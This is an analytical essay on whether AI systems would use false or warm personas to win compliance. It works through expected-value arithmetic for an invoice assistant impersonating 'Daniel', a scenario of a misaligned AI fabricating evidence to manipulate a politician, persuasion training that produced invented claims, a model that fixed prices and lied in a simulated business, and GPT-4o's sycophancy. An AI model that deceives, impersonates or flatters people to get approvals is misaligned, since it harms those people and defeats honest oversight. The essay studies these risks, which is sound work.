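A system that expects to deal with people again would also do better to find trades that benefit both sides and show people true evidence that they will gain. Lyndon Johnson built much of his influence as Democratic leader in the US Senate this way. He learned which committee seats his colleagues wanted and arranged swaps, and even senators who disliked or distrusted him dealt with him. A system that knew what thousands of people wanted could find many more such trades, and it would put them all at risk if it used false rapport to secure one.

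Using the same invented numbers, suppose the harder-to-detect "Daniel" runs a 10% risk of exposure with each request, and that exposure ends all later approvals but has no other consequence. Over ten requests, the false identity would get about 3.3 approvals on average, and the plain assistant 3.0. The plain assistant's average total is higher from the twelfth request on, and by the twentieth it is 6.0, compared with 4.4 for the false identity. The warm persona, with a 5% risk each time, would average at most about 4.9 over twenty requests.

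This objection works well for an owner and her own bookkeeping software. It is weaker where the system contacts many people once each, such as clerks at other companies, because no clerk has future approvals to withhold. It also assumes that exposure damages the system itself, which requires people to recognize the system when they deal with it again. If the clerks conclude that "Daniel" was a scammer and never trace the message to its source, the system can write to the next company as "Priya".

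People tend to distrust strangers because they know a stranger can lie to them and vanish. A false identity that will be used only once is therefore most useful when it is that of someone the victim already trusts, which is why human fraudsters so often pose as the victim's bank.

### Whether a useful system needs a disguise

A system that people already trust may not need a false identity. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another LessWrong post, describes a scenario in which an AI system wants a politician to believe, falsely, that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician once ignored the system's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. The system raises doubts about the adviser in its usual helpful tone. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents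 seem to confirm the story, but the system fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, the system supplies the weakest counterarguments available.

The post argues that it will usually be "completely in your interest to trust what the AI says", so the politician may never think to check the accusation against the adviser. In this argument, trust often comes from the system's competence and very little from its manner, and the post rejects the picture of a salesman talking someone round. The politician knows that the accusation comes from software. The fake emails do involve false identities, since they seem to come from real constituents, but they support a source the politician already believes.

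The better a system's record with someone, the less it gains from a persona, because in the formula a good record raises the chance that the person complies with a plain request. If the owner already approves 90% of plain requests, a persona can add at most ten percentage points, and with V and L equal, a 10% risk of discovery would cancel even that gain. This weakens the case that a system would choose a persona, but it isn't reassuring, because a trusted system could abuse that trust under its own name. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* notes that such a system "only needs to succeed occasionally on specific decisions", while people may have to stay vigilant all the time.

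One commenter on the post doubted that this amounts to extreme persuasiveness, because governments have always had biased technical advisers, who have real influence but do not simply get their way. The post's author replied that an AI system would influence much more of a politician's thinking, for example by summarising the documents they read. Both could be right about different systems, since the author had in mind AI that outperforms humans at every remote job. The post also assumes that the system is trying hard to spread falsehoods, so it is not evidence that systems will try to do so.

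*Slightly super persuasion will do*, also on LessWrong, gives persona a much larger role. It argues that an AI system could gain power through human proxies by appealing to their desire for romantic love, religious awe or a feeling of intellectual superiority. It says that, compared with human cult leaders, "a god that actually responds to prayers is a far ...". If the followers also felt bound to obey, the system would have charismatic authority in Weber's sense.

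The post's evidence is that chatbots have already drawn some people into delusions that damaged their lives. It acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average but predicts that better models will affect others too. One commenter imagines a likeable, though not necessarily clever, system whose talented admirers do difficult work for it. The commenter adds that the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful to it seem surprisingly resistant to becoming attached.

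A system might one day be as persuasive as history's most charismatic leaders and able to adjust its appeal to each follower. But very few people have had such influence, and it depended heavily on circumstances. Rasputin's hold over the Russian imperial couple rested on their belief that he could heal their sick son, and he had no such hold over the noblemen who murdered him. A system could approach many people at once and wait for the right circumstances. But tailoring the message to each person might add little to what advertisers and religions achieve by sorting people into broad groups.

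The four-step argument doesn't depend on any of this. In the invented example, "Daniel" raises the chance of approval from 30% to 50%, a much smaller effect than a cult leader can have.

### Do systems pick their actions by results?

The fourth step assumes that a system has a goal and chooses means to achieve it. The goal only has to last as long as the task, such as getting every invoice approved by the end of the month. Critics may object that a language model answering messages has no lasting goals and therefore no reason to build relationships with people, but a goal that lasts for the task is enough for this step.

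A short-lived goal may even make a false identity more attractive. A system whose goal concerns only this month's invoices loses nothing if the owner finds out next month, but it would have a lot to lose if its goal depended on its standing next year. Lasting goals matter more for a strategy of building up trust for years before abusing it.

Training is the obvious place to check whether systems really select means by their results. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to persuade. Each played the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and had three rounds to convince another model, acting as juror, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, and its reward came almost entirely from the change in the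 juror's stated probability of conviction.

The models became much more persuasive and much less honest. Against a juror who started at 10%, they went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. They also misrepresented real evidence and told the juror outright what to believe more often, although nobody had instructed them to use any of these tactics.

Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy that a judge model detected in a game. The reward is then much like the formula above, with a gain for persuading the juror and a penalty for getting caught. Such strategies fell by more than half, but the models also gained much less persuasiveness. The penalised strategies included impersonating an authority but not paying compliments or reminding someone of past positive interactions, which the researchers classed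 as legitimate. A penalty like this would discourage "Daniel" but not the warm persona, as the checks on names did in the invoice example.

The experiment supports the claim that training models on results produces dishonest methods when those methods work. It is weaker evidence that a system would choose such methods as part of a plan. The models became worse at recognising invented claims as training went on, so some of the fabrication may have been error rather than deceit. In those cases, training selected what worked, and the model need not have weighed its options. The juror was also a language model, which may be easier or harder to fool than a person.

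Other experiments found weaker effects. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that a model with an incentive to deceive did so 51% of the time before any extra training, and that rewarding it for outcomes produced no clear increase. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested whether a small model would try to persuade people without being asked. Adjusting its internal activity to make it more sycophantic or "evil" had little effect, and attempts at persuasion rose reliably only after researchers trained it on examples of persuasion. Rewarding results therefore doesn't always make a model more deceptive, and a model may need to learn persuasion as a habit before it tries to persuade people unprompted.

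Developers can also try to remove an option entirely instead of making it less attractive. A system might still choose an unattractive option if the stakes are high enough, but a system that won't impersonate people at all never compares "Daniel" with the alternatives. Pachocki gives an example from an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went well outside the scope of their task, but they kept to a boundary against social engineering of humans.

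Pachocki doesn't expect such boundaries to hold by themselves. The training behind them can be brittle because it depends on developers covering the right situations and on the model applying what it learned to new ones. Enough training on very hard objectives can also teach a model to bend its principles to fit the goal. An assistant that had learned never to impersonate an employee might then decide that "Daniel" is only a friendly name for the accounts software.

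## The case that training and the market produce personas without any plan

An invoice assistant could send its warm message without having worked out that warmth gets approvals. Its developers may have trained it on friendly answers, and the company selling it may have kept the version that customers liked best. On this view, the system itself has no plan to use its persona on anyone, although people do plan some of its warmth. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly, which Marks and colleagues acknowledge, but they think this explains only part of why Claude seems human.

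### How training selects a character

Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model, their account of how training produces the Assistant character, in four steps:

1. Pre-training gives the model a range of characters, and so a range of guesses about what the Assistant is like. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Each post-training example is evidence about which guess is right. When developers reward an answer, the model gives more weight to the kinds of Assistant that would have given it.
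3. A range of possible Assistants remains after training, so the details of a conversation can still bring out a different one.
4. The Assistant's character largely determines how the system behaves. To predict what the system will do, ask what the Assistant would do.

The second step resembles Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × P(answer | character)

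Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to write as a gracious bookkeeper or a curt clerk. Developers reward a careful, polite reply that the bookkeeper would give 60% of the time and the clerk 20%. One such example moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of the bookkeeper, and three move them to 27 to 1. The model will probably also pick up habits that nobody rewarded, such as saying how much it has enjoyed working with someone, if gracious bookkeepers in the training text tend to say that.

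Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat training purely as updating on evidence. But some experiments suggest that training a model to show one trait can also produce related ones. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, it began to express a desire to harm humans. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. The models seem to have learned what sort of person would give the training answers.

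The wording of the training prompts matters too. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but worded the prompts as explicit requests for it, the model did not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

A reader of the post by Marks and colleagues objected that its account could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so the account would also have seemed successful if the trained model had stayed benign. A co-author replied that the vulnerabilities in the training examples looked egregious or malicious, not accidental. The reader disagreed but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. The objection has some force, and predictions made in advance would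 be better evidence than explanations of known results.

Some of the behaviour that the model explains is useless or harmful to the task, which counts against the idea that the system chose it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Researchers also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and Claude continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal, and think Claude took it from fictional AIs.

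Researchers have also found traces of these characters in the models' internal activity. In GPT-4o, they identified a pattern that grew stronger when narrow training made the model broadly malicious. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and strengthening or weakening it changes how badly the model behaves. Researchers have also found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely the model resembles the Assistant. The axis exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is.

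### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether their account is exhaustive. The system might still surprise someone who fully understood the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals. If it did, something other than the Assistant might be using the Assistant's manner as a tool. They describe several possibilities, which have different implications for the warm invoice message.

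| View | What has goals | What the warmth would be |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters; the model just runs them | The Assistant's own manner |
| Router | Characters, plus a simple mechanism that picks which one to run | A manner the mechanism picks because it did well in training |
| Actor | Another humanlike character, who is playing the Assistant | Possibly an act, with recognisably human motives |
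| Shoggoth (a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction) | The model itself, whose goals may be alien | A mask that the model could take off |

The router is the least familiar of these. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to keep several personas available, estimate how likely the user is to be getting bored, and switch persona when boredom becomes likely. The model would in effect search for the persona that best holds the user's attention, even though none of the personas has that goal.

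A router could even deceive people without any character lying. In another of their examples, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up, and Bob would truthfully say he knows nothing about them.

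A router blurs the line between trained and chosen personas. If training had rewarded it for getting approvals, it might bring out "Daniel in accounts" whenever an approval was needed and drop him afterwards, much as a system with a plan would. But Marks and colleagues expect a router to be unsophisticated, with a goal that is easy to predict from its training, and they doubt it would work well in situations very different from those it was trained on. A system that planned could invent Daniel the first time he was useful, without having been rewarded for it before.

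The operating-system view doesn't rule out chosen personas either. If the Assistant is a character with goals, it can adopt a disguise, as characters in novels do. Claude Opus 4.6, which was supposed to maximise profits in a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. An Assistant that would do that might also sign a message "Daniel". So exhaustiveness matters most for the default manner, because something else could be using the Assistant's warmth only if there is something behind the Assistant, whereas the Assistant could choose a false name itself.

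Marks and colleagues offer two reasons to expect that the Assistant accounts for most of the model's goal-directed behaviour. The first is that post-training may mainly draw out abilities the model already has. The second is that a model that can already simulate people pursuing goals can easily act like a helpful person, so training is likely to reuse that ability rather than build a new agent from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

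Neither reason is conclusive. Programs with no human examples to copy have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any persona. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would create more opportunities for such behaviour to emerge, although they did not notice their theory becoming worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. One commenter on their post expects heavy training to gradually distort the Assistant, for example by changing what it counts as honest, until it resembles no character in the original training text.

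The experiments so far do not settle the matter. When given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the words as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. This counts against a strong shoggoth view, since the model shows little sign of pursuing its own goals outside conversations.

But the Assistant's preferences also appear in text that isn't the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between asking a harmless probability question and asking for help poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads", which led to the harmless question, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training usually gave the two results about equal probability. A shoggoth with the Assistant's preferences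 would explain this, but so would the Assistant's traits carrying over to other characters.

Later work also suggests that the Assistant has a special status among a model's personas. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), post-trained models can recognise when they are producing their own text, which models without post-training cannot do. The paper interprets this as recognition of the Assistant, the nearest thing such a model has to a self. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that a model playing another role keeps a core of internal features associated with the Assistant and adds features specific to the role. A model playing Daniel might therefore still be largely the Assistant underneath. This fits the idea of an Assistant in disguise, but it doesn't show why a model would adopt the disguise.

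### How ratings and repeat visits favour a persona

Selection can favour an influential persona even if nothing in the system aims at influence. Suppose a company tests two versions of its invoice assistant. The plain one keeps 80% of its customers for a year and the warm one 82%, so the company releases the warm one based on retention alone. If warmth also leads customers to approve more invoices, that increase is a side effect the company never measured. A company that compared approvals instead would be selecting for compliance directly, but the assistant still wouldn't need a plan.

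In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction about sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. Human sycophants flatter people to get something, but Du and colleagues argue that sycophancy in AI systems emerges from training data, training objectives and design choices that favour agreement. They add that a skilled human flatterer creates openings for praise, while an AI system mostly waits for the user to express an opinion and then endorses it.

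This difference helps tell the views apart. An assistant that flattered the owner to get an invoice approved would do best to start before making the request, while one trained on ratings might praise her spreadsheet whenever she mentioned it, even with no invoice pending. But the paper is conceptual, and current assistants mostly speak only when prompted, so their flattery would tend to be reactive whatever its cause.

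OpenAI has described one case of this selection in detail. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

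Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, no pre-release test tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions and began withdrawing it three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, adds that a version called "HH" internally had won the trials because users came back more often.

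OpenAI's managers certainly had aims here. According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become their main measure of success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people got done what they came for, and that it watched whether they returned because this showed the product was useful. But people also return to things they are fond of, and return rates don't show which reason applies.

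### What users reward

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people respond to different degrees of sycophancy. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement but remained respectful. A mildly sycophantic version avoided direct criticism, and a strongly sycophantic one agreed with users even when this meant contradicting the facts. The fourth had no persona instructions, so it showed the model's trained default.

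They first ran all four versions on standard tests. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. Another 198 each used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

| Result | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on neutral questions | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Correct after a simulated user kept pushing another answer | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
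| Cleared both sides of the same quarrel of blame | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Discussions in which the person's opinion changed | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Discussions that left the person less confident | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |

All four versions had about the same knowledge, but the default gave up far more correct answers under pressure than the objective version did. Participants still preferred the default, rating it 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective version. They also found the objective version the least respectful of the four.

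A developer that followed these ratings would drop the objective version but would have no reason to make the default more sycophantic, because neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. Ratings may already have made the default about as sycophantic as users will reward. Naveed and Fain similarly suggest that ordinary training may already produce highly agreeable models.

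People did not change their minds more often with the versions they liked more, and the emails were equally good whichever version gave the feedback. So approval can favour a persona that has no extra influence over people's opinions, at least in short conversations. The study can't show whether people disliked the objective version for disagreeing or for sounding cold, because the instructions changed both.

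Sycophancy can also strengthen what people already believe. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people more confident that they were in the right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. This influences behaviour, but it pushes people further in the direction they were already going. An invoice assistant that needed a reluctant owner to approve a payment would gain little by agreeing with her doubts.

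### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Even after OpenAI withdrew the April update, many users remained attached to GPT-4o. The company removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after a large number of paying customers asked for it back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week the model went offline. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model, users mourn loss of their romantic companion* reports that over 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% as a companion. People who post about losing a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users are.

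OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Campaigners objected again, and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on users trying to recreate the model themselves.

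The users who campaigned were attached to this particular model and would not accept its successor, as Weber's account of personal devotion would predict. They also got a large company to change its plans, at least for a while. The model need not have aimed for this, since television viewers have campaigned to save cancelled series in much the same way.

Later models also inherited some of what users had liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI said that feedback from these users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let people adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. But the company withdrew the most flattering version of GPT-4o within days and now lets people turn the warmth down, so selection does not always favour more warmth.

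### Buyers who prefer a servant

Consumers may also resist an AI system that presents itself as their equal. *How giving AI a personality changes the way consumers buy* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Crystal Lee and Yung-Cheng Shen, published in *Psychology & Marketing*. In the first, a simulated online shop showed 634 people a fitness robot presented as a servant, a partner or a competitor. People were most willing to buy the servant and least willing to buy the competitor, which they found threatening and which made them feel less in charge.

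But the partner came a close second, so the result is much stronger evidence against rivals than against friendly equals. In a third experiment, with 643 people, sarcastic humour made the servant much less appealing but hardly affected the partner's appeal, because people took a partner's teasing as banter. These experiments measured what people said they would buy, which may differ from how they treat an assistant after months of use.

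*Servant by default?* (2023) surveyed 729 frequent users of conversational AI such as Alexa and found that they described their relationship with it more as master and assistant than as companions. *Falling out with AI-buddies* (2025) found that presenting an AI system as a partner can backfire when the service fails.

A servant is still a persona, and a deferential assistant can also flatter. If buyers want to feel in charge, the market should favour warm, obliging assistants over ones that issue instructions. An assistant like that could still influence its users, perhaps more easily because they don't expect a servant to steer them.

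### The defence of a designed character

If training will produce some character anyway, developers may do better to design it than leave it to chance. Marks and colleagues argue that a humanlike character makes a system easier to predict, because people can reason about it as they would about a person. Someone who knows that Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests can guess that it would also object to being retrained to answer them.

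A familiar character may also be easier to correct. Developers can add stories about AI systems behaving well to the training text, and Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which doing so improved the assistant's behaviour. If a model represents its own deception much as it represents that of a character in a novel, researchers know what to look for inside it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the helpful assistant as a character designed to be stable, with particular values and traits.

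Marks and colleagues also think suppressing humanlike traits could backfire. If developers train a model to deny having feelings, it may infer that the Assistant has them and is lying. Training the model to say "I don't know" when the truth is "I can't say" could similarly teach it that the Assistant is willing to lie.

The case for more tool-like systems rests partly on the drawbacks of a pleasing character. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the objective version kept far more of its correct answers than the default did, without losing knowledge. Users also have less to grow attached to in a plain tool, so a developer can replace or withdraw it without users campaigning to bring it back. And if a tool starts expressing affection or using a colleague's name, the change is easier to notice than a little extra warmth from an assistant that is always warm.

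A designed character may not last, either. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a LessWrong post, accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but argues that personas can't keep far more capable systems safe. The training text contains no real examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate what its character would want. Heavy training on programming and mathematics would also shape that character in ways that human moral development does not. One commenter replied that a character's motives would probably persist as the system improved, because training would not suddenly push the model toward a different character. Another pointed out that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no wise superhuman examples to follow either.

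Much of the defence concerns stable values and honest answers, which don't require an assistant to say that it enjoyed the spring accounts or would be relieved to see an invoice settled. An assistant can speak plainly without suppressing anything, if developers don't train it to make false denials. Nor are all the characters available to a model human. Marks and colleagues report that internal features related to Alexa and video-game characters are often active when a model plays the Assistant. So a steady, plain-spoken assistant looks possible. But a company that chose its models by user ratings might never sell one, because participants in Naveed and Fain's study gave their lowest ratings to the version that was most accurate under pressure.

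## The case that competence and information matter more than persona

Users may like a warm assistant better without complying with more of its requests, such as approving invoices. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the versions people preferred did not change more of their opinions than the plain version did. Sceptics about personas would expect this, because they think people follow an AI system's advice for much the same reasons they follow a good accountant's.

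The invoice assistant is available at midnight and usually right, and an owner can't easily ignore it once it is part of her firm's payment rules. A first name and a fond remark about the spring accounts can add very little to its influence. They may even make the assistant somewhat less credible, since an owner who wonders why her bookkeeping software is so friendly may check the invoice again.

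Most of the evidence for this view comes from large, randomised experiments on political persuasion, but nearly all of them measure opinions rather than actions such as approving a payment.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with adults in the UK, which collected 76,977 responses. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model for two to ten turns, and then rated the statement again. The model argued for one side of one of 707 issues, using one of eight strategies, which the researchers picked at random. The average version moved people's opinions 9.4 points more than those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much various changes to the system added.

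| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| A newer release of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open Llama models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
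| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

To personalise the argument, the researchers gave the model the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. No method of personalisation added as much as a point. One of the eight strategies the researchers tested was "deep canvassing", in which a campaigner listens without judging and swaps personal stories with the voter. It is probably the closest of the eight to building a relationship, and it did worse than the basic instruction. However, the experiments never varied the model's name or claimed identity, so they test rapport more than persona.

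The number of checkable factual claims a model made was a much better predictor of how persuasive it was. It explained 44% of the variation between conditions, and 75% among commercial models. The claims were often wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a model that runs out of accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws". But a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

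In a later experiment, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026), a language model tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. A version that argued without facts reduced belief by about 7 points less than the ordinary version. Because the experiment removed the facts, it is better evidence that they cause the persuasion than a correlation between claims and results is.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI models and people were, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed its lead only slightly.

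The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers slowed it to the coached debaters' pace and cut its messages from 294 words to about 55. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the debaters. Nobody had told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, and they rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more humanlike than the normal one. The AI therefore became less persuasive even though it seemed more human. Seeming human may still have helped a little, but not enough to make up for making fewer claims.

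The human persuaders' own methods fit the same pattern. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

### Whether it matters that people know it is an AI

A false human identity could even make a system less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's starting position, but some people believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

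Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI is harder to persuade than humans. People in pilot studies rated it that way, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. They saw little point in arguing with it, so they did less to defend their own view. On this account, an AI that signed its message "Daniel" would invite the owner to argue. But she can turn down a payment without arguing by leaving the message unanswered, which is easier to do to software than to a colleague.

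People may also expect an AI to be fairer. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research that found people were more open to opposing views on policy when they heard the message came from an AI. The researchers had expected this, because people tend to think an AI is well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade them.

Other experiments found no advantage for either identity. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 12.6 points after a conversation with an unlabelled chatbot and by 13.1 points after one with a chatbot labelled as AI. The results rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, and 98% of those who saw the label remembered it. But people can often guess that they are talking to a chatbot, so they may have learned little from the label.

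*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* comes closer to testing the effect of a false identity. Its 955 participants discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a language model. The researchers introduced the model as either an AI tool or a human expert, and varied whether its tone was humanlike. Confidence in the beliefs fell in every group, and neither the identity nor the tone made a significant difference.

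In some studies, messages were more persuasive when people thought they came from a human. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human. The review also cites work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for some of the loss.

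*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* contradicts parts of Tomaino's explanation. People who saw an AI label found the conversation more threatening to their freedom than those who saw a human label, and they considered their partner less neutral. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they argued back. Perhaps people resent a machine that corrects their beliefs about health but don't mind one that disagrees with them about exercise.

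These experiments suggest that a human identity does not reliably make arguments more or less persuasive. They are less relevant to "Daniel in accounts", because a participant in a debate about a conspiracy theory can judge the evidence in the messages regardless of who wrote them, while Daniel's name is itself false evidence about the invoice.

### Following a machine because of its job

People sometimes follow a machine that has given them little reason to trust it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit the volunteers had never used instead of the door they had come in through. All 26 followed it, although half had just watched it make mistakes on the way to the room. In smaller follow-up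 trials, most people did not leave the way they had come in, even when the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible exit.

The robot had almost no personality, so its apparent job as an emergency guide may have been enough to make people follow it. But the volunteers were also in a hurry, and they may have trusted the researchers not to put them in danger. The study had no comparison group that followed a human guide or a plain sign, so it is hard to say how much of the obedience was due to the robot.

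More recent work suggests that people do consider a system's record when they have time to think. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made language models, but not human advisers, more persuasive. People also rated the helpful models as more reliable and less deceptive. This supports the idea that an AI system gains influence by being useful. It also means that an assistant with a poor record could not count on people obeying it as they obeyed the robot in the smoke.

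### From changing opinions to getting people to act

A business owner can agree that her firm owes money and still not pay, so an experiment about compliance has to measure what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, people who had talked with a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked with an AI about a neutral topic.

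Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst of eight for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and a strategy that let the model combine all the others added 23.7. The versions that taught people the most also changed their opinions the most, but they did not get more signatures.

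This is a serious problem for the claim that information matters most, at least for compliance. It is much weaker evidence for personas, because all eight strategies worked fairly well and none gave the AI a new identity. The comparison also covers only a few strategies with similar results, so it could have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and getting signatures.

The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The owner is in much the same position if she accepts that the bill is due but hasn't got round to paying it. More facts about the invoice would help her little, but asking "shall I send it now, or on Thursday after payroll?" might help.

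Facts can still prompt people to act if they are about what the action will achieve. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. An AI that explained what donations pay for raised about 15p more per person than professional fundraisers did. But people also found the AI more empathetic than the fundraisers and more enjoyable to talk to, so its manner may have contributed.

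Both effects faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1, and those who had talked with the AI or a fundraiser gave no more than the control group. The AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again after five to ten months. One good conversation therefore seems unlikely to secure approval every month for a year.

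An assistant that people use every week can try to persuade them repeatedly, and it has time to earn their trust. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with a chatbot they had built. For four weeks, 3,160 Americans used it for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued with some of them about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, some of the people who had not been exposed to these arguments had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

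| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Estimated shift in a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

Part of the reason was that four in ten people in the quiet-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage the topic. But Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people the arguments did reach. The chatbot said about 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument, so the difference fits the view that people respond to the amount of information.

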